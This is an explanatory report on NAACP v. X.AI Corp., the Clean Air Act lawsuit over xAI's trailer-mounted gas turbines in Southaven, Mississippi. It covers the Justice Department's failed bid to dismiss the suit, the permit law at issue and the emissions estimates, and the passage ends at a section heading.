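# The Justice Department's intervention for xAI in the NAACP's lawsuit over data-center gas turbines

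## The lawsuit, its parties and the law behind it

*NAACP v. X.AI Corp.* is a federal lawsuit over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that supply power for the AI model Grok. The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sued the AI company xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, which lets private groups take alleged polluters to court. On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asked the court to let the government join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss all of it "with prejudice", meaning that the NAACP could not bring the same claims again. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the NAACP's suit. On 30 October she also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, so the case continues. No court has yet decided whether xAI broke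 the law.

The October 30 order does, however, answer one disputed legal question. Brown ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which relies on CNBC's report of the opinion. Mississippi regulators had told xAI in 2025 that it needed no permit, partly because the turbines sat on trailers and so counted as mobile. The ruling therefore seems to remove a good part of xAI's defense. But Brown was ruling on whether the NAACP's claims may go forward, and did not find that xAI violated anything. The October 19 order also left liability open, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) points out. Ireland's November 3 report on the decision, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026), still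 presents the illegality of the turbines as the NAACP's accusation.

### The parties

The plaintiffs are the national NAACP, founded in 1909, and its Mississippi State Conference. The state conference has over 12,000 members, including more than 140 in DeSoto County, where Southaven is. The national organization has over 2,500 more across the state line in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. An association can sue over harm to its members, so the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes several of them, including a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. Two nonprofit law organizations, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent the plaintiffs, along with Carroll Rhodes, a lawyer for the state conference.

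The defendants are xAI and its wholly owned subsidiary MZX Tech. MZX Tech acquired the land at 2875 Stanton Road South in July 2025 and owns and runs the power plant there (the "Southaven plant"). The NAACP alleges that xAI operates the plant too, and points out that an xAI vice president, Brent Mayo, dealt with the state regulators about the turbines. The NAACP says the electricity goes to Colossus 2, an xAI data center about a mile away in Memphis. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026, so some news reports refer to SpaceX's turbines, but SpaceX is not a defendant. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that xAI asked for dismissal on the same day as the government, arguing that the NAACP lacks standing to sue.

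The Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers, gives the right to join a suit like this one to the EPA Administrator. But only lawyers from the Justice Department, which represents the United States in court, signed the June motion. The NAACP objected to this. In July the Justice Department said that the Administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed its motion, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*.

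The State of Mississippi has sided with xAI, although the NAACP did not sue the state. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), which issues the state's air permits, wrote to xAI on 29 July 2025 that the turbines were exempt from permitting as long as they stayed on their trailers and left the site within twelve months. Governor Tate Reeves wrote a letter opposing the suit, and the Justice Department filed the letter with its motion. The state has also argued that the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment (Hardiman, *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*).

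In March 2026, MDEQ issued MZX Tech an air permit for 41 turbines at the same address. The NAACP (2026) condemned the permit the same day. A month later, the NAACP (2026) and two other groups appealed against it in a separate proceeding. The lawsuit concerns 27 turbines that were already on the site. According to the complaint, these are of entirely different makes and models from the 41, and the permit covers none of them.

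Brown is the chief judge of the federal district court for the Northern District of Mississippi, where the case is number 3:26-cv-00074. The NAACP had to sue there because the Clean Air Act requires a suit over emissions from a fixed installation to be filed in the district where the installation stands. Appeals from Brown's court go to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas.

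### How the Clean Air Act divides the work

EPA sets national standards limiting the levels of certain common pollutants in the air, including ozone, carbon monoxide and fine particles. Each state then writes a state implementation plan (SIP), a set of rules for meeting those standards, and submits it to EPA. EPA can reject a plan or require changes to an existing one that is no longer adequate. Once EPA approves a plan, its rules are enforceable as federal law. This is why a federal judge in Oxford, Mississippi, is interpreting a state's list of permit exemptions, and why MDEQ's reading of that list may not be final.

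EPA can also issue orders, impose penalties or sue on its own, including over violations of a state's plan. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses this in its motion to show that the federal government is the senior enforcer. It cites *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. EPA*, a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court held that EPA may block construction of a facility that a state agency has permitted. The decision also shows that a state's approval does not settle whether a plant complies with federal law, which is a premise of the NAACP's lawsuit.

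The NAACP's first claim rests on the ordinary permit rules in Mississippi's SIP. These require a construction permit before work begins on any new stationary source of air pollution (a building, structure, facility or installation that emits a regulated pollutant), however small. The applicant states the emissions it expects, and the Mississippi Permit Board accepts that figure or sets a stricter one, which becomes a binding limit. The owner must then certify the construction before starting up, and later apply for a permit to operate. The plan exempts fifteen categories from the construction permit, including mobile sources, recreational heaters and equipment for preparing food for retail sale. The NAACP says temporary sources are not exempt, and it disputes both of the reasons in MDEQ's letter.

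Large sources face a further requirement under the "prevention of significant deterioration" (PSD) program, which Congress added in 1977. Nobody may build a "major" source without a PSD permit in an area whose air officially meets the national standards. DeSoto County has that status, although the NAACP cites monitoring data from recent years that show ozone above the limit. For a plant like this one, "major" means the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP estimates that the equipment could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, the gases that help form smog.

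To get a PSD permit, the applicant must show by computer modeling that the plant will not cause air pollution to exceed a national standard, and the public must have a chance to comment. The permit must also impose the "best available control technology", which is a limit on emissions rather than a particular device. The permitting authority sets this limit for each plant and pollutant, based on the greatest reduction achievable after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts. It does so only during permitting, so a company that never applies has no such limit to meet. The lack of a limit is the basis of the second claim, and the NAACP argues that the pollution controls xAI installed voluntarily on some turbines are no substitute for an enforceable requirement.

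The third claim concerns hazardous air pollutants, a list of about 190 substances that can harm people even in very low concentrations. Gas turbines emit one of them, formaldehyde. The thresholds here are far lower. A source is major if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one listed substance, or 25 tons of all of them together. Its owner needs approval before construction and must meet the "maximum achievable control technology" standard for new sources. EPA's rule for stationary combustion turbines sets a formaldehyde limit and requires emissions tests, continuous monitoring and regular reports. Under that rule, a turbine is "stationary" if it is not self-propelled, or intended to be, while performing its function. A turbine that generates power from a parked trailer would appear to fit that definition.

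### Citizen suits under 42 U.S.C. § 7604

EPA or MDEQ could enforce all of these duties, and Section 7604 lets private parties enforce them too. In the official text on govinfo, "any person may commence a civil action on his own behalf", and "person" includes organizations. The section also allows suits against EPA for failing to do something the Act requires, but the NAACP is using the parts that allow suits against polluters.

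Subsection (a)(1) allows suits over violations of an "emission standard or limitation". Congress defined that phrase broadly to include the standards in an approved SIP, any requirement to obtain a permit as a condition of operations, and any requirement of the hazardous-pollutant program. Subsection (a)(3) allows suits against anyone who builds, or proposes to build, a major facility without a PSD permit. The NAACP's claims draw on both subsections, and it matters which one a claim falls under.

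A plaintiff under (a)(1) must notify EPA, the state and the alleged violator, then wait 60 days before suing. A plaintiff who alleges under (a)(3) that a PSD permit is missing can sue at once. The NAACP's lawyers sent a notice covering all the alleged violations on 13 February 2026 and filed the complaint 60 days later, on 14 April.

A citizen who wins gets no damages. The court can order the violator to comply, impose civil penalties, or both, and it can make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. The penalties, up to $124,426 for each day of violation, go to the US Treasury, except that a court can direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit public health or the environment. The Justice Department bases much of its constitutional argument on this arrangement, contending that a private group that seeks fines for the Treasury is exercising a power that belongs to the President.

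The Act already gives governments one way to block a citizen suit, which lawyers call the diligent-prosecution bar. An (a)(1) claim cannot begin if EPA or the state "has commenced and is diligently prosecuting" its own civil action in court over the same violation. A letter saying that no permit is necessary does not qualify, nor does a decision that enforcement would be bad policy. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that EPA has brought no enforcement case against xAI or MZX Tech, and the Justice Department itself says Mississippi declined to enforce. If the government had sued in federal court, the NAACP could still have joined that case, because the Act gives any person the right to do so. The bar also applies only to (a)(1) claims, so the section's wording does not seem to block the claim over the missing PSD permit.

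A private plaintiff must send a copy of the complaint to the Attorney General and to EPA. If the two sides want to settle through a court judgment, the court cannot approve it until the federal government has had time to review the terms. Under subsection (c)(2), in the text on OpenJurist's *42 USC 7604*, the Administrator "may intervene as a matter of right at any time in the proceeding". This means the statute guarantees that the Administrator can become a party to the lawsuit without having to persuade the judge. Under the next sentence of the subsection, a judgment does not bind the United States if it is not a party to the case. The government presumably gives up that protection by joining.

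In its June memorandum, the U.S. Department of Justice paraphrased subsection (c)(2), replacing "the Administrator" with "the United States". The larger problem is that Congress did not specify in § 7604 what the Administrator may do after joining a case. The Justice Department infers a right to end the whole case. The NAACP denies that this right exists, and so far Brown has agreed.

### The case by date

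The NAACP requested a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case is pending, and the court scheduled a hearing on the request for 24 August. Moltzen, writing two months after that date, mentioned the request but no ruling. MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026) made the NAACP's response to xAI's motion to dismiss public on 10 July.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
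|---|---|---|
| 13 February | The NAACP's lawyers send notice of the planned suit to xAI, Mississippi and EPA | NAACP |
| 10 March | MDEQ issues an air permit for 41 other turbines at the Southaven site | NAACP |
| 9 April | The NAACP and two other groups appeal against that permit, in a separate proceeding | NAACP |
| 14 April | The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sue xAI and MZX Tech | NAACP |
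| 6 May | The NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 13 May | The court holds a status conference, after the government gives notice that it may step in | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 26 May | The court schedules the injunction hearing for 24 August | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 15 June | The Justice Department moves to intervene and to dismiss the case (the "June motion") | U.S. Department of Justice |
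| 15 June | xAI files its own motion to dismiss | Mississippi Today |
| July | The Justice Department says that the EPA Administrator also backs the June motion | E&E News |
| 10 July | The NAACP's opposition to xAI's motion becomes public | MLex |
| August | Brown says in a telephone conference that she intends to deny the government's request for dismissal | Moltzen |
| 18 September | The government appeals to the Fifth Circuit, which later refuses to pause the case | The Dispute Index |
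| 19 October | Brown allows the government to intervene and denies it dismissal (the "October 19 order") | The Dispute Index |
| 23 October | The government files a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection (the "crossclaim") | Moltzen |
| 30 October | Brown denies xAI's motion to dismiss (the "October 30 order") | Bot Mutiny |

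## The turbines, their pollution and what the NAACP asks for

xAI built a power plant in Southaven because the electricity grid could not supply Colossus 2 as quickly as the company wanted. As Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, explains, xAI chose portable gas turbines rather than wait for a conventional power plant or a utility upgrade. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, approved another 150 megawatts for xAI in February 2026, according to Live in the Future. That is less than a third of what the first 27 turbines can generate. Waiting would also have been expensive. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt.

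xAI had already done something similar in Memphis. By August 2024 sixteen gas turbines powered its first data center there, Colossus 1, beside the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown, and by the end of March 2025 the site had 35. The NAACP says that an xAI subsidiary installed and started the first sixteen without applying for any air permit. The subsidiary later obtained a permit for a different set of turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At a public meeting Brent Mayo, the xAI vice president, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP takes this to mean that xAI planned to run turbines without permits again, though Mayo could also have been talking about the speed of construction.

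### From 27 turbines to 69

The first three turbines reached Southaven on 1 August 2025, three days after MDEQ's letter. Trinity Consultants, which dealt with MDEQ on xAI's behalf, told the agency in August to expect sixteen turbines, then raised the number to seventeen and then eighteen in early September, and to 27 in December. The NAACP puts the output of those 27 at 495 megawatts or more. Thermal photographs from 31 October 2025 show at least nine of the eighteen turbines then on site running, and Trinity said in December that the last nine would not start until they had pollution controls.

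In its February 2026 notice, the NAACP called the site "functionally, an unpermitted power plant". xAI kept adding turbines after the notice and the lawsuit. By 14 July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number of turbines without federal permits at 59, about twice what xAI had acknowledged.

The fullest count is in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), an agreement of 30 July between the state and MZX Tech. It lists 69 trailer-mounted turbines, with the date each one arrived and the date by which it must stop running. Those dates give the following totals, if every turbine runs until its deadline:

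| Date | Event | Turbines | Nameplate capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | The NAACP sends its notice | 27 | 576 |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues | 37 | 876 |
| 6 May 2026 | The NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction | 54 | 1,346 |
| 15 June 2026 | The Justice Department files the June motion | 60 | 1,506 |
| 15 July 2026 | The last turbines arrive | 69 | 1,776 |
| 28 August 2026 | Deadline for the first eleven retirements | 58 | 1,486 |
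| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for the rest of the original 27 | 42 | 1,200 |
| 14 July 2027 | Deadline for the last turbines | 0 | 0 |

Nameplate capacity is the manufacturer's rating. The turbines produce somewhat less in local conditions, which explains most of the difference between the 576 megawatts given here for the first 27 and the 495 in the complaint.

In early December 2026, up to 58 of the temporary turbines may still run, though the number could be lower because the company says it is removing them rapidly. The count excludes the permanent plant that xAI is building under its March permit. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* also reported new equipment for a Mississippi data center.

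The agreed order lets thirteen of the turbines stay beyond MDEQ's original twelve months because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines. The extra time is up to five months, Mississippi Today reported. Environmental groups objected that the agreement would let xAI send "illegal air pollution into communities" for another year, according to the Memphis Flyer.

### What the turbines could emit

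Almost all the pollution figures in the dispute are estimates of potential emissions. A plant's potential to emit is roughly what it would release by running at full capacity all year with any legally required controls in place. Permit rules use this measure because regulators have to decide before construction begins. The NAACP therefore does not need to prove what the turbines have actually emitted to show that xAI needed a major-source permit. Health effects, however, depend on actual emissions, and there is much less evidence about those.

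Besides the 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 580 tons of carbon monoxide, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. It calls these estimates conservative. Fine particles can reach the lungs and affect the heart, and the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services classifies formaldehyde as a human carcinogen.

In July, Reuters made its own calculation from manufacturers' emissions profiles that Trinity had sent to MDEQ and that were released through a public-records request. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reports that thirty of the Southaven turbines could emit close to 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year if they ran continuously at 80 percent of capacity. The formaldehyde figure is close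 to the NAACP's, but the carbon monoxide figure is about seven times as high. Different assumptions about pollution controls might explain the gap.

Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Reuters that a plant emitting at that rate would be among the 25 US gas plants that emit the most nitrogen oxides. The ranking compares Southaven's potential emissions with other plants' actual emissions, which makes Southaven look worse than a like-for-like comparison would. But the calculation covered only about half of the turbines. By November the allegation had grown to over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These are presumably also potential emissions, for the larger fleet.

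The permit for the permanent plant on the same site allows 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1,200 megawatts of turbines. The NAACP estimates that the 27 temporary turbines could emit four times as much while generating less than half the power, or nearly ten times as much per megawatt.

The difference comes largely from a control called selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the original 27 turbines have it. The other 13, and all 42 that arrived later, have only water injection, which reduces nitrogen oxides by cooling the flame. The NAACP says the best available controls could cut nitrogen oxides from those 55 turbines by 90 percent or more.

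xAI's answer is that it is improving the equipment. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), a statement on xAI's website under a newer company name, promises investment to ensure that all the mobile turbines have advanced controls, including catalytic reduction. But the agreed order, which the company announced in the same statement, requires MZX Tech only to keep using the controls that each turbine already has. The state, for its part, points out that the fourteen turbines with catalysts can meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit. It bases this on the manufacturer's specifications, so this too is an estimate.

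The order required MZX Tech to begin testing those fourteen turbines within 60 days, by late September, and to report the results to MDEQ within 30 days of each test. The tests must cover carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and volatile organic compounds, but they don't have to measure fine particles or report formaldehyde separately. The order doesn't require tests of the other 55 turbines, so even complete results would cover only the cleanest part of the plant.

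### The people and the air nearby

The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice. Nine schools and at least ten church congregations are within three miles, according to the complaint. In the part of DeSoto County within five miles of the turbines, about 46 percent of residents are Black, compared with 33 percent in the whole county. In Shelby County, across the state line in Tennessee, the figures are 94 percent and 52 percent. Tennessee residents breathe the same air but, as The Next Web notes, have no standing in Mississippi's permitting process.

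The company and the NAACP disagree about how clean that air is. SpaceXSI says "current monitoring" shows that local air quality meets or exceeds EPA's standards, but gives no readings. The NAACP points to high ozone readings in Memphis and DeSoto County in recent years, and says that high-ozone days in DeSoto have become more frequent since 2019. The American Lung Association, a health charity, gave DeSoto and Shelby counties an "F" for ozone in 2024. DeSoto has also received a failing grade for particle pollution, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*.

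Neither side's claim isolates the effect of the turbines. Ozone forms in the air from nitrogen oxides and other chemicals, often some distance from the emitter, and the area had an ozone problem before xAI arrived. The NAACP argues that a large new source of nitrogen oxides will make this problem worse. That is plausible, but the monitor readings cannot show how much worse.

In 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the plant, estimated asthma rates are above the county average. In 24 of them, so are estimated rates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a group of lung conditions that includes emphysema. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America has also named Memphis an "asthma capital" because of its emergency-room visits and deaths from asthma. These figures are good evidence that the neighbors are vulnerable to additional pollution, but they do not establish that the turbines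 have made anyone ill.

Live in the Future describes a study by EmPower that predicted an increase in fine particles of 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities near a proposed expansion of Colossus 2. The annual standard that EPA set in 2024 is 9 micrograms. According to the article, the added risk of death is comparable to the annual risk of dying in a drunk-driving crash. However, the study made a prediction about an expansion and did not measure pollution from the turbines in the lawsuit.

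Residents often notice the noise first. Taylor Logsdon, who lives in the Colonial Hills neighborhood with children, told Gaffney that the children say it keeps them awake. xAI has put up a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to muffle the noise. The NAACP's three claims concern only air pollution, but residents have sued separately over the noise.

### The three claims

The first claim is that xAI and MZX Tech built and ran a stationary source without the permits that Mississippi's SIP requires. The NAACP says construction began about 1 August 2025 and operations began in October or earlier. It says the companies never applied for a construction or operating permit for the 27 turbines and never certified the construction. This claim does not depend on the emissions estimates, because the permit rules also cover small sources.

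The companies' main defense is that the turbines are mobile and temporary, so the complaint describes the construction at the site. The turbines stand on concrete pads, which cost more and last longer than gravel or timber mats. Workers have also laid gas, water and electrical lines, installed at least ten transformers and put up two buildings. The NAACP argues that this much construction indicates a long-term power source.

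The second claim concerns the PSD permit for major sources. This claim does rely on the NAACP's estimates, but they could be much too high and still exceed the 250-ton threshold. The estimate for nitrogen oxides is almost seven times the threshold, and the one for carbon monoxide is more than twice it. The NAACP also alleges that at least thirteen turbines lack equipment that would count as the best available control technology for nitrogen oxides.

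The margin is narrower in the third claim, which concerns hazardous pollutants. The NAACP estimates 19 tons of formaldehyde, against a threshold of 10 tons. If the true figure were half the estimate, the plant would fall below that threshold, though it might still exceed the 25-ton threshold for all listed pollutants combined. The NAACP alleges that the companies violated EPA's rules both by not meeting the formaldehyde limit and by not doing the testing and monitoring that go with it.

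### The shutdown and the penalties

The NAACP wants Brown to declare that the companies broke the law and to stop them from running the plant until they have the necessary permits. It also asks Brown to order them to install the best available pollution controls, take other steps to remedy or offset the harm, and pay civil penalties and legal costs. It requested the preliminary injunction because a final judgment could take years.

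All of the original 27 turbines are due to stop running by 31 December 2026, so an order covering only those would change little after that date. But the NAACP asked for an injunction against operating the plant, "including" the 27 turbines, and this wording may be broad enough to cover the 42 that arrived later. Retiring the turbines would not by itself eliminate penalties for the months they ran.

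The possible penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. At the maximum of $124,426 a day, a single violation lasting 30 days could bring a penalty of up to $3,732,780. If each of the 27 turbines counted separately, the maximum for the same 30 days would be $100,785,060. The complaint seems to fit a lower count better, since the NAACP describes the plant as one source and brings three claims over it. For three violations, the 30-day maximum would be $11,198,340.

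These are upper limits, and the judge decides the actual sum. Under 42 U.S.C. § 7413(e), Brown would have to consider the company's size, compliance history and good-faith efforts to comply, and how the penalty would affect it. She would also weigh how long the violation lasted, how serious it was, what the company gained from it, any penalties already paid for it and other factors that justice may require. xAI could cite MDEQ's letter as evidence of good faith. The NAACP could point to the turbines in Memphis and to the 42 that xAI added after receiving notice of the suit.

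xAI's financial gain could be the largest factor in setting the penalty. By Cleanview's estimate, 495 megawatts of computing would bring in roughly $14 million to $16 million in revenue a day. The maximum daily penalty is less than 1 percent of that for one violation and about a quarter of it for 27. Not all of that revenue would be profit, and a court would have to work out how much of it came from starting without a permit. Still, a shutdown would probably cost xAI far more than the penalties.

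## xAI's defense that it needs no permit and that the NAACP cannot sue

xAI owes no penalties at all if the turbines never needed permits, and this was the main argument in its motion to dismiss. According to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026), the company argued that Mississippi's air rules treat the turbines as "mobile sources", which do not need the construction and operating permits that stationary sources need. It also argued that the Clean Air Act does not let the NAACP sue on its members' behalf. Brown rejected both arguments on 30 October, along with xAI's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional.

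### MDEQ's letter

On 25 July 2025 xAI's vice president of operations wrote to MDEQ that the company planned to "build energy resources" on its land in DeSoto County, beginning with temporary gas turbines. MDEQ replied four days later with a two-paragraph letter. It called the turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because xAI intended to keep each at the site for less than twelve months. Neither letter cited a rule that exempts temporary sources, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

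xAI has used this letter in two ways. Its lawyers argued both that MDEQ had signed off on the turbines and that the state's rules allowed them, as Hardiman reports in *SpaceX says Mississippi regulators approved turbines*. The second argument is about what the rules mean. The first could matter even if MDEQ misread them, because xAI would then have done what its regulator told it was legal. In July the company added that the NAACP was trying to interfere with the decisions of the government bodies that Congress put in charge of the Act, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

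xAI's position has some merit because Mississippi wrote and administers these rules, and a company that asks the regulator and gets a written answer has done what most people would expect. But the rules in an approved SIP are also federal law, and bodies other than MDEQ can enforce them. The NAACP argues in its complaint that MDEQ has no authority to exempt sources that need permits under the Clean Air Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

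The NAACP cites two federal decisions from 2002. In one, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let a citizen suit over mussel farming go ahead even though the state agency had decided that the farms needed no permit. In the other, a trial court in Indiana held that a state's decision that no permit is needed does not stop the federal government from enforcing the Clean Air Act. Neither decision binds a court in Mississippi, and the mussel case arose under the Clean Water Act. Still, if a state agency's letter could block a citizen suit, the diligent-prosecution bar would have little purpose, since a state could protect a company without ever taking it to court.

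Brown agreed with the NAACP about the letter. She found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that the position did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, had suggested that companies treat a state's approval as important but not conclusive, particularly where federal rules suggest otherwise.

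The letter could still help xAI reduce a penalty, but it would not excuse the violation if, as the NAACP argues, the Act imposes strict liability, meaning that a company can violate it without intending to.

### What makes a source mobile

Mississippi's SIP exempts mobile sources from the construction permit but does not define them. Much of the dispute is about how to fill that gap, and it involves several definitions:

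| Term | Where it appears | Wording or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary source | Mississippi's SIP | A "building, structure, facility, or installation which emits or may emit" a regulated pollutant |
| Mobile source | Mississippi's SIP | Exempt from the construction permit; no definition |
| Mobile source | EPA regulation, 40 C.F.R. § 51.50 | "a motor vehicle, nonroad engine or nonroad vehicle" |
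| Nonroad engine | Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. § 7550(10) | An internal combustion engine outside the Act's standards for new stationary sources (section 111) and new motor vehicles (section 202) |
| Stationary combustion turbine | EPA's standards for new turbines | Not "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function" |

xAI's reading has some appeal if "mobile" has its everyday meaning, because a truck can haul a trailer away. The twelve-month limit also has a parallel in federal law, although MDEQ did not cite one. Under an EPA regulation, 40 C.F.R. § 1068.30, a portable engine can count as a nonroad engine, and a trailer is one sign that it is portable. It loses that status if it stays in one place for more than twelve months. MDEQ may have had this rule in mind.

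The NAACP relies on the same regulation, which also excludes from the nonroad engine category any engine subject to a federal performance standard under section 111. It argues that a mobile source, under EPA's definition, must be a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines are not vehicles, the NAACP says, because they do not propel themselves or carry anything. It says that turbines burning fuel at a rate of more than 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of heat an hour cannot be nonroad engines either, because EPA has set section 111 standards for gas turbines above that size.

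The size threshold is unlikely to help xAI. By the NAACP's figures, the first 27 turbines generate an average of about 18 megawatts each. Producing that much electricity would take more than 60 million Btu an hour even if the turbines wasted no heat, and real turbines waste a lot of it.

The NAACP argues that the turbines are not mobile because the federal standards for stationary turbines cover them. This is not circular, because those standards classify a machine by whether it moves while it works. A turbine that generates electricity on a parked trailer is therefore stationary, even if the trailer later leaves, while a lawnmower is not. The argument is sound if the federal definitions apply to Mississippi's undefined term.

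The NAACP also emphasizes the turbines' size. The Solar SMT-130, one of the models at the site, is 14 feet tall and almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. Another model weighs more than 400,000 pounds. Greenberg Traurig compares the smaller one to two semi-trailers end to end. The NAACP contrasts them with the generators that builders carry by hand or wheel on a cart, which it considers the natural meaning of a nonroad engine. The turbines' size makes the everyday reading of "mobile" less attractive, but none of the definitions in the table has a weight limit, and very heavy things can be portable.

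The connections between the turbines are probably better evidence. Gas, water and electrical lines run to each turbine, and together the turbines power one data center. The SIP's definition of a stationary source includes a "facility", which seems to describe the whole arrangement fairly, even if a truck could remove any single turbine.

Shelby County, Tennessee, has required a permit for the same turbine model. The permit it issued for fifteen SMT-130 turbines at xAI's Memphis site limits several pollutants and requires the best available control technology. This weakens any suggestion that such turbines are inherently exempt from permitting, but it does not determine how Mississippi should treat one that stays on its trailer for less than a year.

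Stan reports that Brown concluded the Southaven plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She used federal law, as the NAACP had asked, rather than MDEQ's interpretation to fill the gap in the SIP. If each state agency could decide for itself what an undefined term in its plan means, the same turbine could need a permit in Tennessee but none a mile away in Mississippi.

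### What EPA has said about turbines on trailers

In January 2026, three months before the NAACP sued, EPA addressed trailer-mounted turbines while revising its performance standards, which limit emissions from new combustion turbines. In the preamble explaining the rule, EPA wrote that a turbine could sit on a vehicle or trailer "for portability and still be considered stationary". It added that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources and not as nonroad engines.

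Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, the case page of the NAACP's lawyers, describes the January rule as a decision that such turbines need permits before they can run. That slightly overstates the rule, because performance standards are separate from permits, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the parties may dispute whether the rule has any bearing on PSD permits. But the rule does matter indirectly, because it confirms that the section 111 standards cover turbines on trailers. Under the NAACP's argument, turbines covered by those standards are not nonroad engines. If they are therefore not mobile sources, the ordinary permit rules apply.

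EPA's January preamble is also hard to reconcile with the government's position in this case. The Justice Department says EPA has rejected the NAACP's theory that xAI needed permits before construction, and the NAACP cites the preamble in reply. The preamble isn't a decision about Southaven, so EPA could hold both views, for example by arguing that "stationary" means one thing for performance standards and another for permits. EPA would then have to explain why Mississippi's permit rules should use the narrower meaning.

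Greenberg Traurig identifies another problem for the government. If EPA has only expressed an informal view that xAI needs no permit, a court may find that view too weak to block a lawsuit that Congress authorized. If EPA has made a definitive decision, that decision could itself be challenged in court.

### Temporary turbines and the permanent plant

MDEQ's other reason, that the turbines are temporary, has less support in the rules. As the NAACP points out, Mississippi's SIP specifically mentions facilities "located only temporarily at a site". It lets the state's Permit Board give them a permit covering the whole state or several areas, so that an operator who moves equipment does not have to reapply at each site. The SIP does not exempt these facilities, and this provision would be odd if they needed no permit.

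MDEQ's approach of applying the twelve-month limit to each turbine separately would also let a company run a power plant indefinitely without a permit by replacing every turbine after eleven months. The NAACP calls this a perpetual exemption "on an installment plan". EPA's regulation on portable engines prevents this by adding a replacement engine's time to that of the engine it replaces, if both do the same job.

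The thirteen turbines that the agreed order lets stay beyond twelve months would no longer be temporary under MDEQ's letter and would exceed the time limit in EPA's regulation.

For the PSD claim, xAI might argue that it never began construction in the legal sense. Under 40 C.F.R. § 52.21(b)(11), actual construction means physical work on the site that is "of a permanent nature", such as foundations or underground pipes. The NAACP points to the concrete slabs, transformers and supply lines already at the site, which its expert says would take significant time to remove. The NAACP seems to have the stronger argument because the regulation names foundations as an example. But whether particular slabs and pipes are permanent is partly a question of fact, and xAI can bring its own expert.

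On 22 August 2025, about three weeks after the first temporary turbines arrived, MZX Tech applied for a PSD permit for the plant that xAI is building to replace the trailers. It revised the application in January 2026, and MDEQ granted the permit two months later. So xAI and MDEQ do not deny that a gas plant of this size can need a PSD permit, and their case depends entirely on the trailers and the time limit.

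That permit does not excuse any earlier failure to get one. When MDEQ issued it, the NAACP complained that the permit left out the turbines already running. Mississippi's SIP provides that a later permit "does not release the permittee from liability" for having built or operated equipment without one. xAI could therefore comply with the new permit and still owe penalties for the temporary turbines.

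### Whether the NAACP can sue for its members

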